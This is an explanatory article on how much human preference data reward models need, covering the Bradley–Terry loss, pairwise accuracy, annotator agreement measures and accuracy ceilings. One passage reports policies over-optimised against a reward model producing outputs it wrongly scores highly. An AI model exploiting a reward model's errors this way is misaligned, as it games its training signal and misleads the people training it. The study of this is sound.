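# How much human preference data a reward model needs

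## What does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. The higher the score, the more likely people are to prefer that response to another one for the same prompt. Developers of language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which the language model, called the policy, produces responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of response that score well.

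RLHF exists because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a faithful summary. But people can compare two attempts, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to modern neural networks. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. A program that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could grade, so the researchers fitted a reward model to the contractors' choices and used it to score the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and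 about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general requests. Their annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

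### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Stiennon and colleagues print a post in which a 20-year-old man, about to cycle to the beach for his first ever date, asks for tips. Summary A mentions that it is his first date, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous. Summary B mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and includes a question about what to bring. The post and its two summaries form one comparison. An annotator reads all three texts and judges which summary would better convey the post to someone who could not read it. If the annotator picks A, that choice is one label. A second annotator's choice would be another label on the same comparison.

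The label records only that summary A is better than summary B, even if the annotator thought both were poor. Some projects ask annotators for a graded answer, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the grades to a plain choice between A and B before training.

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number, the score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the simplest version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The new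 layer's weights are random at first, so the score is too.

To train the network, developers need a rule that connects scores to verdicts. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

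Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) = 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A about 69% of the time.

Training then penalises the network according to how improbable the actual verdict was under its scores. The penalty, or loss, for one label is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

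with the natural logarithm. The annotator chose A, so the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Had the annotator chose B instead, the difference would have been −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps.

| Score gap | Probability of preferring the higher-scored response | Loss if the annotator prefers it | Loss if the annotator prefers the other |
|---|---|---|---|
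| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

After each label, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the preferred response scores a little higher relative to the rejected one. The strength of the adjustment equals the probability the network had given to the opposite verdict, which is 0.31 in the example. If the label had favored B, the adjustment would have gone the other way with a strength of 0.69. A network that already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin therefore barely changes after another label that confirms the ranking.

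Researchers have tried many variations on this loss. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the 0.69 in the example to 0.67 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Meta's Llama 2 used a loss that required a wider gap between scores when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped this requirement after seeing diminishing gains. The plain version is still used, including to train the reward models in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026).

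Once the reward model has its weights, the annotators' part is over for the time being. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts away from the supervised model it started from:

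R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

The fraction is the probability of the summary y under the current policy π divided by its probability under the starting model π_SFT, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If β were 0.1 and summary A were 20 times as probable under π as under π_SFT, the penalty would be 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30, which would reduce the score of 1.2 to a reward of 0.90.

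The penalty is needed because optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised lightly against an early reward model, annotators liked the summaries better. With heavier optimisation, annotators judged the summaries to be worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and repeating the process.

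### What the score means

Suppose someone adds 100 to both scores in the example, so that summary A has 101.2 and summary B has 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability remains 0.69 and the loss 0.37. No number of comparisons can show which pair of scores is right, because both pairs fit every label equally well. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written summaries average zero, and Ouyang and colleagues do the same with the answers their annotators wrote as demonstrations.

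The shift could even differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. If a summary of the beach post scores 1.2 and a summary of a post about tax returns scores 0.4, the comparisons give no direct evidence that the first summary is better.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gap between two scores determines the predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scored response. If 100 annotators judge the beach summaries and 69 choose A, the network settles on a gap of 0.8, which reproduces that split. At that gap, each of the 69 labels for A pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.31, each of the 31 labels for B pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.69, and the two forces cancel. Doubling every score would leave the ranking of responses the same, but the gap of 1.6 would wrongly imply an 83% preference for A.

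Human preference depends on many factors, but a reward model reduces it to a single number. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies his book, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among these factors, along with the annotator's culture and even the layout of the screen. A single comparison does not show which of them decided the annotator's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about caution and concision: a comparison does not show how much weight the annotator gave to each, and the reward model has to infer one scale from many such choices.

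The larger of the reward models Stiennon and colleagues tested learned a good deal about meaning from human comparisons, but it also came to favour long summaries more than the annotators did. The researchers asked annotators to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But when an edit improved a summary and also shortened it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

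### Pairwise accuracy

The standard measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy. Developers keep some comparisons out of training (the held-out set), use the reward model to score both responses in each, and count how often the response the annotator preferred gets the higher score. If that happens in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, pairwise accuracy is 70%.

An untrained reward model scores the preferred response higher about 50% of the time, because its scores are unrelated to the annotators' choices. An accuracy of 60% is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text, had long been a standard measure of summary quality. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched annotators' choices about 50% of the time, which is about what chance would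 give. Their reward models matched those choices 62% of the time.

Accuracy between 60% and 80% is normal when the held-out labels come from people, partly because people disagree with one another. Accuracy also depends on whether those people supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four groups and tested them on labels from the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unfamiliar annotators and 72.4% for those who had supplied the training data, so most of what the models had learned also applied to new annotators.

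Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two responses' scores, so a pair ranked correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly by 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends also testing the reward model's calibration and the behaviour of the policy trained with it. If the model is well calibrated, then when its scores imply, for example, a 69% preference for a response, people choose that response about 69% of the time. Lambert's lecture calls reward-model accuracy a "proxy for a proxy", because the reward model stands in for human judgement and accuracy stands in for how well the reward model will serve in training.

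### Why the number of comparisons is a poor first question

Published projects have used very different amounts of preference data. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human judgments per task, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 26 million preference pairs, most of which humans did not label individually.

The size of a preference dataset is ambiguous because it can be counted in prompts or in comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so their 33,000 training prompts could produce between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons that share a prompt provide much of the same information. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in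 a single pass through the data, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons as one unit.

A more basic difficulty is that a reward model can learn little even from a very large set of comparisons. This can happen for three reasons, and each has a test for a project to pass before it buys many more labels.

Preference labels may be inconsistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that they are judgements made under time pressure and ambiguity, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. If annotators split evenly on every comparison, the loss is lowest when both responses have the same score, and training on ten million labels instead of ten thousand would only bring the scores closer to equal. To check agreement, a team can have two or more annotators label the same comparisons and see whether they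 agree clearly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

A set of comparisons can be labelled consistently and still leave out what the reward model needs to learn. Comparisons between Reddit summaries contain no direct evidence about computer code, and comparisons in which one response is always very bad teach the model little about telling a good response from a slightly better one. Lambert adds that language models write in different ways, so developers want on-policy comparisons, which use responses from the model they are currently training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that openly available reward models are weak largely because of preference data with narrow scope, machine-made labels and poor quality control. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a widely used test, shared a base model or had very similar training data. A team can check coverage by comparing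 the prompts, responses and difficulty levels in its set with those the reward model will be used on.

The remaining possibility is that the held-out set is too small to show whether the new labels helped. On a set of 200 comparisons, an improvement of one percentage point is only two comparisons, and a different sample of 200 could easily erase it. Before buying any labels, a team can calculate how many held-out comparisons it would need to distinguish its current reward model from the better one it hopes to get.

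## How much do annotators agree, and how accurate can a reward model then be?

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 comparisons, each time choosing between a first and a second response. The counts might look like this.

| | Annotator 2 prefers the first | Annotator 2 prefers the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 prefers the first | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Annotator 1 prefers the second | 16 | 34 | 50 |
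| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The annotators give the same verdict on 38 + 34 = 72 comparisons, so the agreement rate A is 72%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance by measuring how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the annotators covered:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E is the agreement expected from two people who choose at random but pick each option as often as the real annotators did. In the table, E = 0.50 × 0.54 + 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.50, so κ = 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44. When annotators pick the two options equally often, E is 0.5 and κ equals 2A − 1. Most preference projects come close to this even split, since they can shuffle which response appears first.

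When one label dominates, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models grade how faithfully legal answers followed their source documents. The models agreed 84.3% of the time. But 86% of the answers received the top grade, so chance would have produced 74.7% agreement, and kappa was 0.379.

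Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among three or more annotators. For graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of four steps counts 16 times as much as a gap of one step.

Krippendorff's alpha is more general. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

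where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels at random among the comparisons. It can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales. For the table above it comes to 0.44, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Kappa and alpha both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

### How precisely a pilot measures agreement

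A team can estimate A with a small pilot before it buys labels in bulk. Suppose three annotators label each of 300 comparisons. On each comparison they either all agree, in which case all three pairs of annotators match, or they split two to one, in which case one pair out of three matches. If u is the share of unanimous comparisons, then

A = u + (1 − u)/3

An agreement rate of 72% therefore corresponds to 58% unanimous comparisons. Each comparison contributes either 1 or 1/3 to the average. The standard deviation of these contributions is (2/3) × √(0.58 × 0.42) = 0.33. Dividing by √300 gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of roughly ±4 points. The corresponding kappa is 0.44 ± 0.07.

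The team could instead use the same 900 labels for 450 comparisons with two labels each, which would give a margin of ±4.1 points rather than ±3.7. With only 75 comparisons and two labels each, the margin would be about ±10 points, too wide to distinguish good agreement from mediocre. These margins account only for the uncertainty from which comparisons are chosen. If the same three people do all the labelling, the pilot measures how well those three agree, and new recruits may agree at a different rate.

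### Published agreement rates

Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. The ±4% is one standard error, so the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 81%. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time on the same kind of comparison. When calculating agreement with researchers, the team excluded comparisons where either person expressed indifference, which tends to raise the rate.

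Agreement depended heavily on how hard the comparison was. Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one was written by a human and the other by a model trained only to imitate human summaries. Agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. When researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement reached about 95%.

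In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts. Chance agreement was therefore 25%, so the project's much lower agreement rates aren't directly comparable with rates for two-way choices. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47, equivalent to 73% agreement on a two-way choice. They agreed with the hired annotators only 46% of the time on summaries (a kappa of 0.28) and 38% of the time on texts meant to sound positive (a kappa of 0.17).

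Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to follow general written requests. They reported that the annotators who supplied its training data agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, who supplied none of that data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time. The test, which selected annotators partly for their sensitivity to harmful content, was evidently not necessary for high agreement.

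In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) collected new labels for 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 assistant data, a widely used public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Two people judged each item, from a pool of 33 annotators in a graduate computer science course, and they could answer that they had no preference. The reported figures imply that both annotators chose the same response on about 50% of items, both had no preference on 9%, only one had no preference on 22%, and they chose opposite responses on 19%. The agreement rate therefore depends on how ties are counted.

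| Treatment of "no preference" | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| The two answers must match exactly | 59% |
| Half credit if only one annotator has no preference | 70% |
| Leave out every item where either has no preference | 72% |
| "No preference" counts as agreeing with anything | 81% |

The third row uses the rule that Stiennon and colleagues used for agreement with researchers, and the result is close to theirs. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of language models trained on open instruction data, used the half-credit rule and found 72% agreement on 119 examples. The treatment of ties can change the agreement rate by more than 20 points, so it should be checked before published rates are compared.

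Newer datasets mostly give similar results, even with expert annotators. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare long research reports. Three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs. They agreed 71.4% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.428) and were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was about 75% for law and regulation (kappa 0.503) and about 67% for the arts (kappa 0.348). There were few easy pairs, because the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question before labelling began. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, agreement between people was higher, close to 80% on 300 prompts, each with responses from two different language models.

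Filtering can make agreement look much higher. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to grade each comparison on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. The weighted kappa was 0.489. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and dropped comparisons where those three were far apart or the average preference was close to zero. This raised kappa to 0.878. The filtered set may well be cleaner to train on, but kappa rose because the team removed disagreement, so the higher value does not predict how often a new annotator would agree on a new comparison.

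### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree because they make mistakes, the instructions are unclear, the responses are about equally good, or their tastes or values differ. These causes need different remedies, but a low agreement rate does not show which is responsible.

**Slips** occur when an annotator misreads a response, clicks the wrong button or gets tired. A team can detect them by showing the same person the same comparisons a few days later, with the earlier choices hidden. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, did this with ten participants who had compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries. After three days, they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Differences in taste between people cannot explain the changes, because each participant's choices were compared only with their own earlier ones.

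Participants repeated their first choice in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had called one response "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". Near-ties would produce this pattern, but with so few comparisons the 15-point difference has a margin of about ±22 points. Carelessness is a more likely explanation when people abandon a strong preference. Suitable remedies are shorter sessions, test questions with an obvious answer, and a second label on the same comparison. The study removed 151 of its 972 original judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

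**Unclear instructions** lead annotators to apply a different standard from the one the team intended. The team can test for this by labelling some comparisons itself. If its members agree with each other much more often than they agree with the annotators, unclear instructions are a likely cause. On summaries, Ziegler and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47 among themselves but 0.28 between themselves and the annotators. They suspected that some annotators were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

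The remedy is better instructions and training. In the later summarisation project, paid training showed annotators which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, and 10–20% of their comparisons came from a common pool so the team could monitor agreement. They also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Agreement between annotators and researchers rose to 77% (a kappa of 0.54), while agreement among researchers was 73% (a kappa of 0.46), about the same as in the earlier project. The two projects also differed in other ways, including the number of options, so training may not explain the whole increase.

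Discussion is also a useful test, but the 95% agreement that the OpenAI researchers reached through it is hard to interpret, because they may have clarified the standard or only settled individual cases. A team can check which of these discussion does for its own annotators by having them discuss one batch and then label a new batch separately. If they agree more on the new batch than they did before, the discussion improved their shared understanding, and its conclusions are worth adding to the instructions.

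**Near-ties** are comparisons between two responses that are about equally good. Ziegler and colleagues expected many of them because they often compared similar texts from a single policy, and they noted that people disagreed on such pairs even when they understood the task the same way. A team can test for near-ties by asking annotators how strong each preference is and checking whether disagreements are concentrated among slight preferences. Often no remedy is needed, because little is lost whichever response the annotator picks. A graded scale or a tie option will at least record that the choice was close.

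Some apparent ties contain a real difference. Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call two valid responses equal, so that they would compare the responses more closely. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Dsouza and Kovatchev doubt that ambiguity is mainly a property of the pair. Their annotators also rated each response on its own, and the items with large disagreements in one format overlapped by only about 25% with those in the other. They conclude that difficulty depends more on task design than on the individual items. But each item had only two annotators, so chance strongly affected which items showed large disagreements. The overlap could therefore be low even if some pairs really were harder than others.

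**Differences in taste or values** persist even when annotators are careful and the instructions are clear. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. Two randomly chosen annotators will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but each will always repeat their own verdict on the same pair. If instead every annotator had a 60% chance of picking the short answer each time, they would agree with themselves and with each other 52% of the time. A team can therefore look for stable differences by comparing how often annotators repeat their own verdicts with how often they match other people's. A large gap suggests that annotators differ in taste or read the instructions differently. If the gap remains after the instructions are clarified, taste is the better explanation.

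Dsouza and Kovatchev's data suggest that differences in taste played a limited part in the disagreement between annotators in their study. When the same annotator judged the same responses in both formats, the two verdicts matched exactly 60% of the time, compared with 59% for two different people making direct comparisons. The difference was wider on weighted kappa, 0.50 compared with 0.40. The change of format could itself have altered some verdicts, so repeating the same question would have been a better test.

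More labels will measure a difference in values more precisely but will not remove it, so someone has to decide whose preference should count. Ouyang and colleagues faced this choice for requests where a helpful answer might cause harm. They prioritised helpfulness in the training data, but asked annotators to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. On tasks where people disagree about what the model should do, Stiennon and colleagues recommend hiring annotators from the groups the model will affect, rather than treating the researchers' labels as the standard. Another option is to train a reward model that distinguishes between groups of users.

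Disagreements are easier to diagnose if annotators score separate qualities before giving an overall verdict. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then choose the better response and write down the reason. Ouyang and colleagues also collected yes-or-no answers about particular faults, such as invented facts or a failure to follow the instruction. If two annotators give different scores for correctness, one may have missed an error, and a third person can check. If they give the same scores but opposite verdicts, they are weighing the qualities differently, and the instructions should set priorities. The instructions for the summarisation project, for instance, gave more weight to conveying the essence of a post than to being concise or matching its style.

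There is little evidence that scoring qualities separately also raises agreement. The weighted kappa of 0.489 in HelpSteer2-Preference is only slightly higher than the 0.43 that Dsouza and Kovatchev obtained with deliberately generic instructions, and the two projects used different scales and responses.

### Deriving the accuracy ceiling

Annotator disagreement limits a reward model's pairwise accuracy because each held-out label is usually one person's judgment. When two annotators choose opposite responses, the model can match only one of them.

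Take a single comparison and let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response. Two randomly chosen annotators both pick the first with probability p², and both pick the second with probability (1 − p)². Averaging over all comparisons gives

A = mean of [p² + (1 − p)²]

A reward model ranks the same two responses the same way every time. The best it can do is favour the response that most annotators prefer, which matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Therefore

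accuracy ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p)

If 80% of annotators prefer the first response, two annotators agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a reward model that scores the first response higher agrees with an annotator 80% of the time. The reward model does better because it always picks the majority's choice, whereas either annotator might be in the minority.

To compare A with the ceiling in general, let d be the difference between the majority's share and the minority's share. For an 80–20 split, d is 0.6. The agreement rate on one comparison is then (1 + d²)/2 and the highest possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never greater than d, so the ceiling can never be lower than A. And since the average of d can never exceed the square root of the average of d², which equals √(2A − 1), there is an upper limit as well:

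A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

When A = 72%, 2A − 1 is 0.44 and its square root is 0.663, so the upper limit on accuracy is 83%. The next table shows how sets with the same agreement rate can have different upper limits.

| How annotators divide | Agreement rate | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 44% of comparisons, evenly split on 56% | 72% | 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 72% |
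| 95–5 on 40% of comparisons, 75–25 on 46%, 55–45 on 14% | 72% | 80% |
| 83–17 on every comparison | 72% | 83% |

In the first set, annotators either agree on a comparison or split evenly, and no reward model can do better than guess on the even splits. In the last set, most people prefer the same answer in every comparison, so a good enough reward model could always pick it. Real sets are presumably somewhere in between, like the one in the middle row.

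The same formula gives the range for other agreement rates.

| Agreement rate | Kappa (equally frequent options) | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 65% | 77% |
| 72% | 0.44 | 72% | 83% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 90% | 95% |

A reward model may still learn something when annotators agree only 55% of the time, although its accuracy on single labels could not exceed 66%. The maximum accuracy falls to chance only when agreement is 50%.

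### Can a reward model beat the agreement rate?

The experts in Lv and colleagues' study agreed 71.4% of the time, which means the maximum accuracy a reward model could achieve on single labels is between 71.4% and 83%. Researchers often treat the agreement rate itself as the maximum, as Lv and colleagues do when they call it a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels.

Their test labels were also majority votes of three experts, which are more predictable than single verdicts. If experts split 83–17 on every pair, a majority of three would favour the more popular report with probability 0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 92%. The limit on their test set is therefore between 71% and 92%. Their best model, which generates scoring criteria for each question, reached 65.68%. It could be anywhere from 6 to 26 points below the limit, so the agreement rate does not support their conclusion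 that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

The summarisation project gives direct evidence that a predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Its annotators agreed with researchers 72% of the time on one subset of the data, and the majority verdict of three annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. In *TaP*, a language model used as an annotator agreed with a person up to 90.33% of the time, although people agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. The 90.33% figure was the best of several pairings on 300 prompts, so luck probably contributed.

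Reward models nevertheless tend to match annotators about as often as annotators match each other. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues matched annotators 66.5% of the time, while annotators matched each other 66.9% of the time. The InstructGPT reward models matched their training annotators 72.4% of the time, and those annotators matched each other 72.6% of the time. The accuracy ceilings could still be as high as 79% and 84%, which would leave 11 to 13 points to gain.

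Reward models should be less accurate where annotators are divided, because the maximum possible accuracy is lower there. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different language models' answers are, found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well on responses of similar quality and on those that divided annotators. The paper attributes this to developers training reward models mostly on examples that people agree about. The study used average human ratings, which smooths out some of the differences between individuals.

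The ceiling formula can also be used to estimate a minimum agreement rate from a reward model's accuracy. An accuracy of q on a large set of single labels implies an agreement rate of at least q² + (1 − q)². In *DualEval* (2026), a study of methods for evaluating language models, the better of two reward models predicted the human winner in 87.5% of 120 maths comparisons, which implies that people would agree at least 78% of the time. On 200 miscellaneous comparisons, its accuracy was 71.5%, which implies at least 59% agreement. The study excluded ties and reported no agreement rate for these pairs, so we cannot tell how close the reward model came to its ceiling.

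Any ceiling on accuracy applies only to a particular set of comparisons and a particular group of annotators. Harder pairs lower it. Information about the annotator can raise it, because the reward model can then predict that one person will prefer the short answer and another the detailed one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses stored facts about each user to do this. The ceiling then depends on how consistently people repeat their own verdicts. If they repeat strong preferences 73.9% of the time, the ceiling lies between 74% and 85%. The model's accuracy on such preferences was 72.8%.

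A reward model may also fall slightly short of the ceiling because it gives each response a single score. If most people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of three scores can reproduce all three preferences.

A pilot with three labels per comparison cannot narrow the range of possible accuracy ceilings beyond what the agreement rate A already gives, because the share of unanimous comparisons can be calculated from A. The margin of error in A widens the range. If A is 72% ± 4 points, the ceiling could be anywhere from 68% to 86%.

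A team can find out whether its ceiling is nearer to 72% or to 83% by collecting more labels on fewer comparisons. Suppose ten annotators label each of 100 comparisons, giving 1,000 labels, and A is again 72%. If people all agree on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, about 44 will be unanimous and most of the others will divide close to five against five. If people split 83–17 on every comparison, only about 16 will be unanimous, and most of the others will divide between seven to three and nine to one.

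## Can more labels make up for disagreement?

More labels can make up for disagreement if annotators' errors are random. The number needed rises steeply as agreement falls towards 50%, and no number of labels will correct an error that most annotators share.

### The cost of inconsistent labels

Suppose one response in every comparison is better, and each annotator picks it with probability q, independently of the others. As before, the agreement rate is A = q² + (1 − q)², which rearranges to 2A − 1 = (2q − 1)².

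Now count each label as +1 if it favours the better response and −1 if it favours the worse one. Perfectly reliable labels average +1. Labels from annotators who are right with probability q average q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. At 72% agreement q is 83%, so the average is 0.66, and any pattern in people's preferences shows up in the labels at about two-thirds of its full strength. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting a signal 0.66 times as strong therefore takes 1/0.66² = 2.3 times as many labels. In general,

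multiplier = 1 / (2q − 1)² = 1 / (2A − 1)

When annotators pick the two options equally often, this is simply 1/κ.

| Agreement rate | How often an annotator is right | Multiplier | Labels needed to match 10,000 perfectly consistent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 1.25 | 12,500 |
| 80% | 89% | 1.7 | 17,000 |
| 72% | 83% | 2.3 | 23,000 |
| 65% | 77% | 3.3 | 33,000 |
| 60% | 72% | 5 | 50,000 |
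| 55% | 66% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 51% | 57% | 50 | 500,000 |
| 50% | 50% | no limit | no number is enough |

The formula is an approximation. It assumes that errors are independent of each other and of the content of the responses. It also assumes that each label gives only a little information about any one pattern, so the reward model has to average over many labels. If every verdict depended on a single feature, a few consistent labels would be enough to identify it, and the square-root rule would not apply.

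Finally, the formula treats annotators as equally reliable on every comparison, which they are not. In a set with 72% agreement, annotators might be unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. A reward model that could distinguish the two kinds would learn only from the unanimous comparisons, so it would need 1/0.44 = 2.3 times as many labels, as before. A reward model that gave every label equal weight would get an average signal of only 0.44 and need 1/0.44² = 5.2 times as many. At 72% agreement the multiplier can therefore range from 2.3 to 5.2, and at 60% from 5 to 25.

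### Disagreement as a measure of closeness

The multiplier treats all disagreement as error, but under the Bradley–Terry model disagreement also indicates how close two responses are in value. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains what the model assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula. In this account, no annotator chooses at random, and a 69–31 split means that the two values are 0.8 apart.

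Measuring the size of the gap between two responses requires some disagreement. If all 100 annotators chose the same response, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and we could tell only which response was better. With n labels on one comparison and a share p for the preferred response, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). For 100 labels, the standard error is 0.22 at a 69–31 split and 0.71 at 98–2. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theoretical error bounds and recommend comparing responses that are relatively close in value.

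Low agreement may come more from responses that are close in quality than from poor annotators. Sun and colleagues work through an example in which the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve and annotators find small differences harder to judge. Annotators pick the better response 67.5% of the time when their sensitivity to differences in quality, multiplied by the standard deviation of quality, is 1, and 77.8% of the time when it is 2. A team could get that improvement from annotators who are twice as sensitive or from responses that vary twice as much in quality.

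### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how label errors affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen comparisons. They used four public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons each, and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their peak accuracy on held-out comparisons. The researchers conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped.

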